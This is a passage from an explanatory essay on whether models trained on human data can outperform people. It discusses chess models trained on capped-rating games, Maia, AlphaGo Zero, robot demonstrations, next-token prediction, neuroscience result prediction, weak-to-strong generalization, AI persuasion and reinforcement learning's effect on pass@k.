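The choice of scans also makes radiologists look worse than they are, because it leaves out every cancer they caught the first time. And anyone can find more cancers by flagging more scans. In one outside group, REDMOD wrongly flagged about 19 percent of healthy patients. If 1 in 100 people scanned went on to develop the disease, then out of every 10,000 people, it would flag about 73 who would get cancer and nearly 1,900 who wouldn't. Mayo Clinic is now following high-risk patients in a study that counts false alarms as well as early detections.

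## Chess players, robots and simulated experts

In chess, the result of a game shows who played better, whereas many other comparisons between models and people depend on someone's judgement of the right answer. A rating system combines a player's results into one number, so researchers can train a model only on games by players below a chosen rating, then measure whether it plays better than all of them.

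In the widely used Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. That is 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and 0.95 for a gap of 500. Lichess, a free chess website whose games are public, uses a descendant of this system. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, give the average Lichess rating as 1525, with 5 percent of players below 1000 and 10 percent above 2000.

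### Chess games with a cap on the players' ratings

*Transcendence* describes three 50-million-parameter models trained on Lichess games from 2023. The models learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The games were plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. They received no rules, player ratings or view of the board, so they had to infer where the pieces were from the list of moves, as a blindfolded player does.

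Each model then played 300 games against three strengths of Stockfish, whose ratings the researchers had estimated. A model lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the transcendence propositions predict. The third model didn't outperform the players in its data.

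The first model is rated 450 to 500 points above the best players it learned from, enough to score at least 93 percent against them. This is a clear case of transcendence, but those players were among the weakest on Lichess. The model ended up about as good as the site's average player, which is far below superhuman level.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took the positions from 100 games that the first model played against the weakest Stockfish. In each position, they compared the model's move at the lowest temperature with 100 moves sampled from it at temperature 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. It made little difference in most positions but added more than 5 points in some.

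The five-point gain is an average over 100 possible moves, so it can come from avoiding an occasional large blunder. Suppose a model plays a sound move nine times out of ten and otherwise makes a blunder that cuts its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, say from 70 to 20 percent. It loses 5 points on average, and always playing the sound move would avoid that loss. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and lose it with one such mistake, so removing a few of them can raise a rating a great deal. The model still didn't play especially well. Its move was Stockfish's first choice 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent at a temperature of 1.

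*Transcendence* treats the model's advantage over the players in its data as the removal of their errors, not as evidence of "novel abstract reasoning". Every good move the model played could have been one that those players often found.

The researchers think the third model failed because its data were less varied. They measured variety by the entropy of the moves that people played in the same position:

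variety = −Σ p log p / log(number of legal moves)

where p is the share of players who chose a given move. If everyone plays the same move, variety is 0. If players divide evenly between four of 30 legal moves, it is 0.41. Average variety fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 and again to 1500. On this view, a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 isn't a stronger player with random mistakes added.

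Three models are too few to establish this, and the measure only covers positions that many people have reached, which are mostly openings and endgames. A simpler simulation in the same paper gives better support because the researchers could set the variety themselves. Five artificial experts each used a different distorted version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. A model trained on their labels outperformed the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

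### Mistakes that players share

An earlier project shows that chess players' mistakes are only partly random. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team trained nine models, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each model learned from 12 million Lichess games between players with similar ratings, and the models ranged from the 1100s to the 1900s. Unlike the text-based models, Maia receives the board position and the last six moves by each side. It then outputs the most probable human move without searching ahead.

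The nine models predicted the exact move that a person played between 46 and 53 percent of the time, and each did best on players near the level it had learned from. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, found this surprising because weaker players might have played good moves and just made random blunders more often. Those blunders would have been impossible to predict. But when people made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

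In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write that each of Maia's nine models also plays above the level of its training games. They compare the model trained on players rated 1100 to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. On Lichess, that model was rated 1510 in one recent game and 1582 in a slower one, about 400 points above the players it learned from. These ratings may be somewhat off because people choose whether to play against it, but the gain is close to that of the text model trained on players below 1000.

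Averaging does not remove every mistake. If it did, all nine models would play the same moves, but the models of the lowest- and highest-rated players agreed in only 65 percent of positions. The 1100 model chose the same move as Leela, a very strong chess program, in 57 percent of positions, and the 1900 model in 63 percent. Anderson and colleagues show one position in which a tempting pawn move is wrong, and the models predict that people stop playing it at a rating of about 1500. A vote among weaker players would choose that move however many took part, because they tend to make the same mistake. Similarly, a vote among people who mistake huskies in snow for wolves would get those dogs wrong.

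Maia's results also cast some doubt on the explanation for the third text model's failure. If players rated 1500 and above make too few independent mistakes for averaging to help, the higher Maia models shouldn't outperform their teachers either, but Anderson and colleagues report that they do. The two tests differ, since a Maia model only has to play better than a narrow band of players, while the text model had to beat the top of a wide range. Another possible explanation is that a small network that can't see the board won't get much beyond 1500, whatever games it is trained on. Training the same network on stronger players' games would help decide between the two explanations.

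### Simulated experts

Real players' mistakes are partly random and partly shared, and researchers can't control the proportions. Abreu and colleagues therefore simulated the experts and invented the facts. They started with a real knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two things, such as a person and a country. They kept its structure but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no language model could already know the answers.

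Each simulated expert received its own copy of the graph, with some facts right and others wrong. Each wrong fact had an incorrect item of the same type as the right one, such as a different country. The experts "wrote" paragraphs from their copies, in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y", and the researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs. They tested it by removing the end of a true sentence and checking whether the model completed it correctly.

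With this set-up, Abreu and colleagues tested the three ways in which a model might outperform its sources. They differ in who knows the answer:

| | Who can answer the question | What the data need |
|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Every expert has some chance of being right | Many experts with independent errors |
| Skill selection | Some experts know the subject | Experts who write mostly about what they know |
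| Skill generalization | Nobody, though different experts know the parts | Many examples of combining facts |

In the denoising test, every expert knew the same share of the facts and made random mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model completed more than 80 percent of the sentences correctly, but only when it gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. With fewer experts, the model gained less because the same wrong answers made up a larger share of the text.

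For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert a different mixture of strengths. They also controlled how far the experts kept to their own subjects. An expert who knew a share s of a group wrote down each fact in it with probability

αs + (1 − α)

At α = 0, experts write about everything equally often, while at α = 1 they never write about a group they know nothing about. The researchers tried values between 0.8 and 1, and accuracy rose with α. With enough experts, the model came close to a perfect score even though each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts.

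Even a little writing outside one's own subject can matter. Suppose one expert in 100 knows a certain fact and the other 99 know nothing about its subject. At α = 0.8, each of the 99 writes about it a fifth as often as the one who knows it, so there are about 20 wrong statements for every right one. If all 99 believe the same myth, the model learns the myth. At α = 0.99, right statements slightly outnumber wrong ones, so the model learns the fact. The people who know a subject can be a minority, as long as they write most of the text about it.

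Skill generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Ann's brother is Ben, and another knows that Ben works in Oslo. Neither can say where Ann's brother works, but a model that learned from both might be able to. In this test, the experts wrote only true facts, and the researchers added as many as 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. They then tested the model on questions that needed facts from two different experts.

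The billion-parameter model had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34 percent of the combined questions. Guessing from simple patterns, such as which country occurs most often with a given relation, would score 20 percent. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Rewording the separate facts in different ways raised accuracy to 37 percent, but rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

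The model's accuracy rose above 60 percent when it could write down the intermediate step, in this case that Ann's brother is Ben. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because each step is known to at least one expert. A model may therefore combine what different people know fairly often when it writes out its steps, but it rarely does so when it answers directly.

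These experiments show that each effect can happen and which features of the data it depends on. They can't show how large the effects are in real writing, where people copy each other's mistakes and the most confident writers aren't always those who know most. The three categories also leave out what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery. The answers to the two-step questions always followed from facts that somebody had written down, but a strategy nobody has tried doesn't follow from anyone's facts in that way. In the best-known example of a program finding such a strategy, the program didn't learn from people.

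### Go from human games and from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, started by learning to predict human players' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, so learning from self-play can be compared with learning from human games.

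AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and gives a probability p for each move, along with a prediction v of who will win. Before each move, a search program plays out 1,600 short continuations. The network's probabilities guide it at first, but it returns more often to moves that turn out well. The share of continuations that begin with a given move, π, becomes the new target for that move. After the game, training lowers

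loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where z is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (There is also a small penalty on large weights.) Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that it works well and spends 70 percent of its continuations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 0.7. The improved network guides the next search, which finds still better moves.

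The second term is the same cross-entropy that a model minimises when it imitates people. The network therefore still learns by imitation, but the player it copies is stronger because it looks ahead. The network has a better player to copy for as long as the search improves on its own play.

The human-trained network learned from mostly amateur games on an online Go server. The table compares how well the networks predicted professional games. The second column gives the average squared error in predicting the winner, scaled so that always predicting even chances would score 0.25.

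| | Professional moves predicted (%) | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3 | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0 | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what professionals would play. When the two networks played each other using the same kind of search, the self-taught network was ahead within 24 hours of training. It was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, although it had never trained on human games. Maia shows the same conflict between predicting people and playing well. When its developers added search to the model, it matched human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often.

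After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis write that it is strong because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

The results support only part of that explanation. Another version, AlphaGo Master, learned first from human games and then through the same kind of self-play. It beat the strongest professionals 60 games to 0, so starting from human data didn't limit it to human level. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed board features and an older method of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the human games.

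The results show that a human-trained player was weaker than a self-taught one, but they don't show that imitation stops at human level. The Maia models make it quite likely that the human-trained player was better than the typical amateur in its data. Self-play lets a player keep improving after the mistakes in the human games have averaged out.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from searching during play. The full program was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. Its network was rated only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead. That was still almost as strong as the first AlphaGo, which used search to beat the European champion.

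Few tasks suit this method as well as Go. The rules determine exactly what happens after each move and who has won, so the program could play 4.9 million games in three days without anyone judging them. Silver and Sutton want this kind of grounded score for other fields.

### A robot with a restricted demonstrator

A robot picking up an object usually has no rules for scoring its attempts, but human demonstrations can provide a score. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied demonstrators who know what to do but have poor controls. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may have to move it sideways, then forwards, then down, even though the arm can move in all three directions at once. A robot that copies the demonstrations learns this slow, jerky path along with the task.

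Li and colleagues use the demonstrations to learn a measure of progress instead. A position from which the demonstrator needed k more steps to finish gets the value

δ^k

where δ is slightly below 1. If δ is 0.95, a position 20 steps from the end is worth 0.36, one ten steps from the end 0.60, and the end itself 1. The robot then learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out movements and receives a reward equal to the increase in value, whatever action produced it. Later rewards count for less, so it pays to finish quickly.

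An earlier method worked in much the same way but gave low values to positions that the demonstrator had never visited, which discouraged the robot from trying a shortcut. The new method fills in those values. It runs its progress estimator several times on each of the robot's positions, with random parts switched off, and counts a position as reliable if the estimates vary no more than they do for the demonstrator's positions. When the robot's path leads from one reliable position to another, the positions in between get values that rise smoothly from the first to the second.

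In one simulated test, the demonstrator could move only along the rows and columns of a grid, and it went around the edge from one corner to the opposite one. The learner could also move diagonally. Suppose the route around the edge takes 20 steps and the diagonal takes ten. The method relies on its values for both corners, so it treats the middle of the diagonal as ten of the demonstrator's steps from the goal, and each diagonal step counts as two steps of progress. Of the methods the researchers compared, only this one found the diagonal route.

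In a simulated maze, the demonstrators could use only a tenth of the full acceleration. The new method reached the goal every time and always used actions outside the demonstrators' range, while direct copying of the demonstrations succeeded 12 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a policy in simulation for a real robot arm, using demonstrations from a joystick that controlled only one direction at a time. The arm picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that copied the demonstrations.

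The human baseline here is a person using a restrictive joystick. Someone using their own hand would probably need only a few seconds, so the robot overcame the limits of the controls, not of human skill. It also improved on its demonstrations differently from the chess models. Averaging more demonstrations with the same joystick wouldn't have produced a smooth path, because they would all have had the same jerky one. The robot took only the goal from the person and found the movements by trial and error.

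This requires the demonstrator to be right about the goal. It also requires a task with a definite end, because the value of every position depends on its distance from the end. Li and colleagues say that their method doesn't yet extend to tasks without a definite end, which would include wiping a table until it is clean enough or keeping a walking robot steady on rough ground.

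## Language models and the part played by reinforcement learning

Like the robot arm, chatbots learn partly from people and partly by trial and error. A chatbot starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning. When a chatbot outperforms people, either kind of training could be the reason.

There is strong evidence that next-word training makes language models better than people at predicting text, and fairly good evidence that it makes them better than people at one or more useful tasks. The evidence that it makes them better than the best experts at hard problems is much less clear, because the models that do best on those problems have usually had reinforcement learning too.

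### Predicting the next word

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where people predicted text one token at a time, as language models do. (Tokens are usually words or pieces of words.) A player read part of a random web page, guessed the next token, saw the right one and then guessed the token after that. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same kind of text, and a model more than a thousand times smaller still beat every player.

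Practice hardly helped. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and they all scored between 26 and 32 percent. Combining people's guesses doesn't seem to be enough to match the models either. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 50 people's combined guesses about a podcast transcript were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the older model GPT-2.

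Not knowing how the models split words into tokens put the players at a disadvantage that had little to do with understanding text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. That may be because the splitting had confused people, or because counting only whole words also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

Guessing the likeliest token isn't quite what a language model trains to do, since it has to give a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. Nobody can write out that many probabilities, so in a second experiment 54 people compared two candidates at a time. One was the real next token and the other came from a small language model. The person said how likely each was to be the real one. If r(x) is how likely a person considers token x compared with the real token, then the probability that the person gives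 the real token is

1 / (sum of r(x) over all tokens)

Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and someone thought the second was half as likely as the real one and the third a quarter as likely. These relative likelihoods add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the real token would have a probability of 1/1.75, or 57 percent. The researchers estimated the full sum from a sample of plausible tokens for each of 120 passages. On this measure, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

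This second result is less reliable. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and the players could choose only from eleven levels between 1 and 99 percent. It also penalizes overconfidence heavily, and Shlegeris and colleagues think that part of the players' poor score reflects how bad people are at putting numbers on their beliefs. The first experiment doesn't have these problems, and its gap is large enough that the basic result is fairly safe.

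GPT-2 was much worse than people at writing a coherent page, yet better at guessing the next token of someone else's, which supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. A writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways that particular writer might continue. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. For example, a model that knows the names of thousands of small-town mayors will predict better than a person when one is mentioned, but knowing those names doesn't help it plan.

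### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell what an experiment had found. The test used 200 pairs of study summaries. One summary in each pair came from a study published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. A neuroscientist wrote the other, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for instance by saying that activity in a brain region fell when it had risen. The task was to pick the real summary.

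The models didn't answer in words. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to a model, using

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

and took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. If the average loss is 2.00 on one version and 2.05 on the other, the perplexities are 7.4 and 7.8, and the model has chosen the first.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4 percent and 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Every model beat the experts' average. The experts had about ten years' experience each, and many were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. When Luo and colleagues kept only the answers from people whose self-rated expertise on that question was in the top fifth, accuracy rose only to 66.2 percent.

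Reinforcement learning can't explain this lead, because the base models did better than versions of the same models that developers later trained for conversation.

A model could also do well because it had seen the real summaries before. Luo and colleagues found no sign of memorisation, and the models did no better on studies from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in draft. For the most convincing check, the researchers trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which couldn't have included the test studies. The largest, with 774 million parameters, scored 72 percent, well above the experts.

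The models did much worse when they received only the sentences with the altered result. They had therefore been using the background and methods as well, as a scientist would have to, rather than just noticing that the altered summaries read less naturally. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text with the order reversed also did very well on the test, so models can learn from the literature without reading it in the order that people do.

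Luo and colleagues compared the models with typical experts working from memory. They excluded anyone who admitted to looking things up, whereas the models had trained on far more papers than anyone could read. Each person answered only nine questions, too few to identify the best individual. If everyone had the same 63 percent chance on each question, about three of the 171 would get all nine right by luck. The study also didn't test how well a specialist would do with a day to consult the literature.

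The models also outperformed the experts in some way other than averaging out their mistakes. Because papers report measurements, a model that learns from thousands of papers can pick up regularities that no single author knew about. How hard a question was for the models was only weakly correlated with how hard it was for people (0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another). If the models were just like the experts but made fewer mistakes, the correlation with people would probably be higher.

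### Strong models with weak teachers

Next-word training can also leave a model with abilities that it doesn't show until somebody trains it on the right task. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the starting point for several of the theorems described earlier, tested how good the labels for that training have to be. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. The measure of success is

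share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy on test examples and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if its labels had been perfect scores 1.

In one of their ImageNet experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student was a DINO network, which had learned from photographs without any labels, plus one extra layer trained on AlexNet's predictions. The student scored 64.2 percent. The same network scored 74.9 percent when trained with correct labels, so the student had recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5 percent, of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that score. A weaker DINO network recovered more of its gap, 57.8 percent, but reached only 60.7 percent accuracy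 because it also scored lower with correct labels.

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Training the student to trust its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
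| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra next-word training on the chats |

Training the student to trust itself means changing the target that it learns from:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest models. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, but the student gives it a fairly high probability. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer even though the teacher favors no. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The method can only work if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

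Whether a student model can outperform a weaker teacher depends on what the student learned before training on the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues think the weak labels mostly show the student which task to do, and the ability comes from its earlier training. The DINO result fits this explanation well, since AlexNet's labels alone don't contain the information needed to beat AlexNet by nearly eight points. The chess puzzle results also fit, because some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had covered up ability that was already there.

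How much students improve on their labels also depends on the kind of mistake in them, as the mathematics predicts. The researchers made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students did much better than their labels when the mistakes were random, but they quickly copied mistakes that fell on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn. In the most extreme version, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into the question itself ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"). Students trained in the ordinary way then recovered only 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent on the original questions.

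Large students were rather bad at copying small models' mistakes, which helped them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human teachers, since a model trained on internet text has already learned a lot about how people go wrong and could easily copy their errors. Their students began to copy the teacher's mistakes when trained for too long, sometimes during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and further experiments with language models. It traces the limits mainly to the weak teacher and to an objective that rewards agreement with it, and recommends against training the student for too long.

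In these experiments, the students surpassed small models on questions whose answers people know. This is a narrower result than models surpassing people, which the experiments are sometimes taken to show. As Burns and colleagues point out, similar questions and answers had probably appeared in the text that the students first learned from, and this may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. Weak labels might also bring out an ability that no person has, if next-word training has given a model one, but these experiments can't show whether such abilities exist.

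### Arguing with debating champions

By 2026, chatbots were beating some of the best human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

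| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

This is a much tougher human baseline than most studies use. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even then, the highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

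The AI's lead came largely from speed. An elite debater took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, it did as well as the coached debaters, to within about 1.7 points, even though its conversations averaged 6.4 turns compared with 4.7 for the debaters.

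So a model can beat the best people without arguing better than they do, line for line. Copying a good debater's skill and typing a hundred times faster might be enough, and the argument for a human ceiling never ruled that out. It is about how good the answers are, and it has nothing to say about how many of them a system can produce in a minute. A debater with unlimited time to write might well hold out against the AI, though someone would have to keep the audience from wandering off. (Changing someone's mind is also a different thing from being right.)

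The study can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training either, because it tested finished systems, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and not the base models behind them. The Mathematical Olympiad medals that Patel cites against Sutton have the same problem. To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, researchers have to compare a model before and after it.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

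Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a solution and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

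Everyone agrees that this raises scores. The dispute is over whether the model learns to solve new problems or becomes more reliable on problems that it could already solve now and then. To tell these apart, Yue and colleagues gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts in all and c of them are right, the estimate is

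pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With ten attempts and two right answers, pass@1 is 20 percent. For three attempts it is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A one time in ten and problem B one time in twenty. After reinforcement learning, it solves A nine times in ten and never solves B. Its pass@1 has risen from 7.5 to 45 percent. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

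Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
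| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

As training continued, single-attempt scores rose while 256-attempt scores fell. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model showed the same crossover, as did models for programming and for problems that include pictures. On 30 hard problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

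#### How the training works

The way the training works makes this result unsurprising. In one popular method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets the score

(reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce a right answer in a group of eight less than 1 percent of the time.

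AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became stronger than any person, so reinforcement learning can find new strategies. Yue and colleagues point to the number of options as a reason language models differ. Even a random game of Go ends with a winner, which gives the program something to learn from. Random strings of tokens almost never form a correct proof, so a language model has to start from what it learned from text. Starting there makes training possible, but it also means that the model mostly explores solutions its base model might have written.

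#### Reasons for doubt

Lucky guesses can inflate scores on the many-attempts measure. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems where its reasoning could be judged. Results were similar for programs, which are much harder to get right by luck. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though six problems is a small sample.

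The paper's results are also less uniform than its headline claim. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, the base model solved 96.2 percent within 256 attempts, and all six reinforcement learning methods did slightly better, solving between 96.4 and 97.4 percent. Three of the six also beat the base model's 69.1 percent on the new problems from the harder set, though the best reached only 69.7 percent. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never did. These differences are tiny and may be due to chance. They suggest that moderate training leaves the range of solvable problems roughly unchanged, and that the clearer losses come with longer training.

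Several methods failed to prevent the losses. Giving the model 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still scored higher in the end. Making the trained model's answers more varied at test time also helped only slightly. A penalty for moving away from the base model made the score over many attempts much worse, although it might be expected to preserve the base model's range.

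Imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, did extend the range of problems a model could solve, which reverses the usual picture. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The smaller model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 isn't human and had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the result leaves open whether the teacher's ability came from imitating humans or from reinforcement learning.

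In contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones. This might help because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no reward to learn from. Once it can do the separate steps reliably, it may sometimes combine them to solve the problem, and training can then reinforce those successes. Yue and colleagues' result would then apply to a particular way of training and not to reinforcement learning in general. They allow for this possibility and suggest better exploration, longer training and tasks in which a model can act, see what happens and try again.

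Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Given enough attempts, a program that typed at random would eventually produce any proof, so saying that the base model could already solve a problem means little without a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues argue that a few hundred is a realistic limit, which is reasonable for someone who can check answers automatically. But a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useless to someone who needs a diagnosis or a legal opinion, and training that makes it right nine times in ten accounts for nearly all of its value to that person.

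If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, as sceptics argue, then any solution that a trained model finds and no person could have found must already have been within the base model's reach. Next-word training, mostly on human writing, would then have passed human level without anyone noticing. If reinforcement learning does add new abilities, the limit of imitation may be much lower. Yue and colleagues' experiments don't show which is true of the strongest systems, because they used open models with at most 32 billion parameters on problems that people had already solved. A better test would give a base model a few hundred attempts at a problem that experts had failed to solve but its trained version had solved after reinforcement learning.
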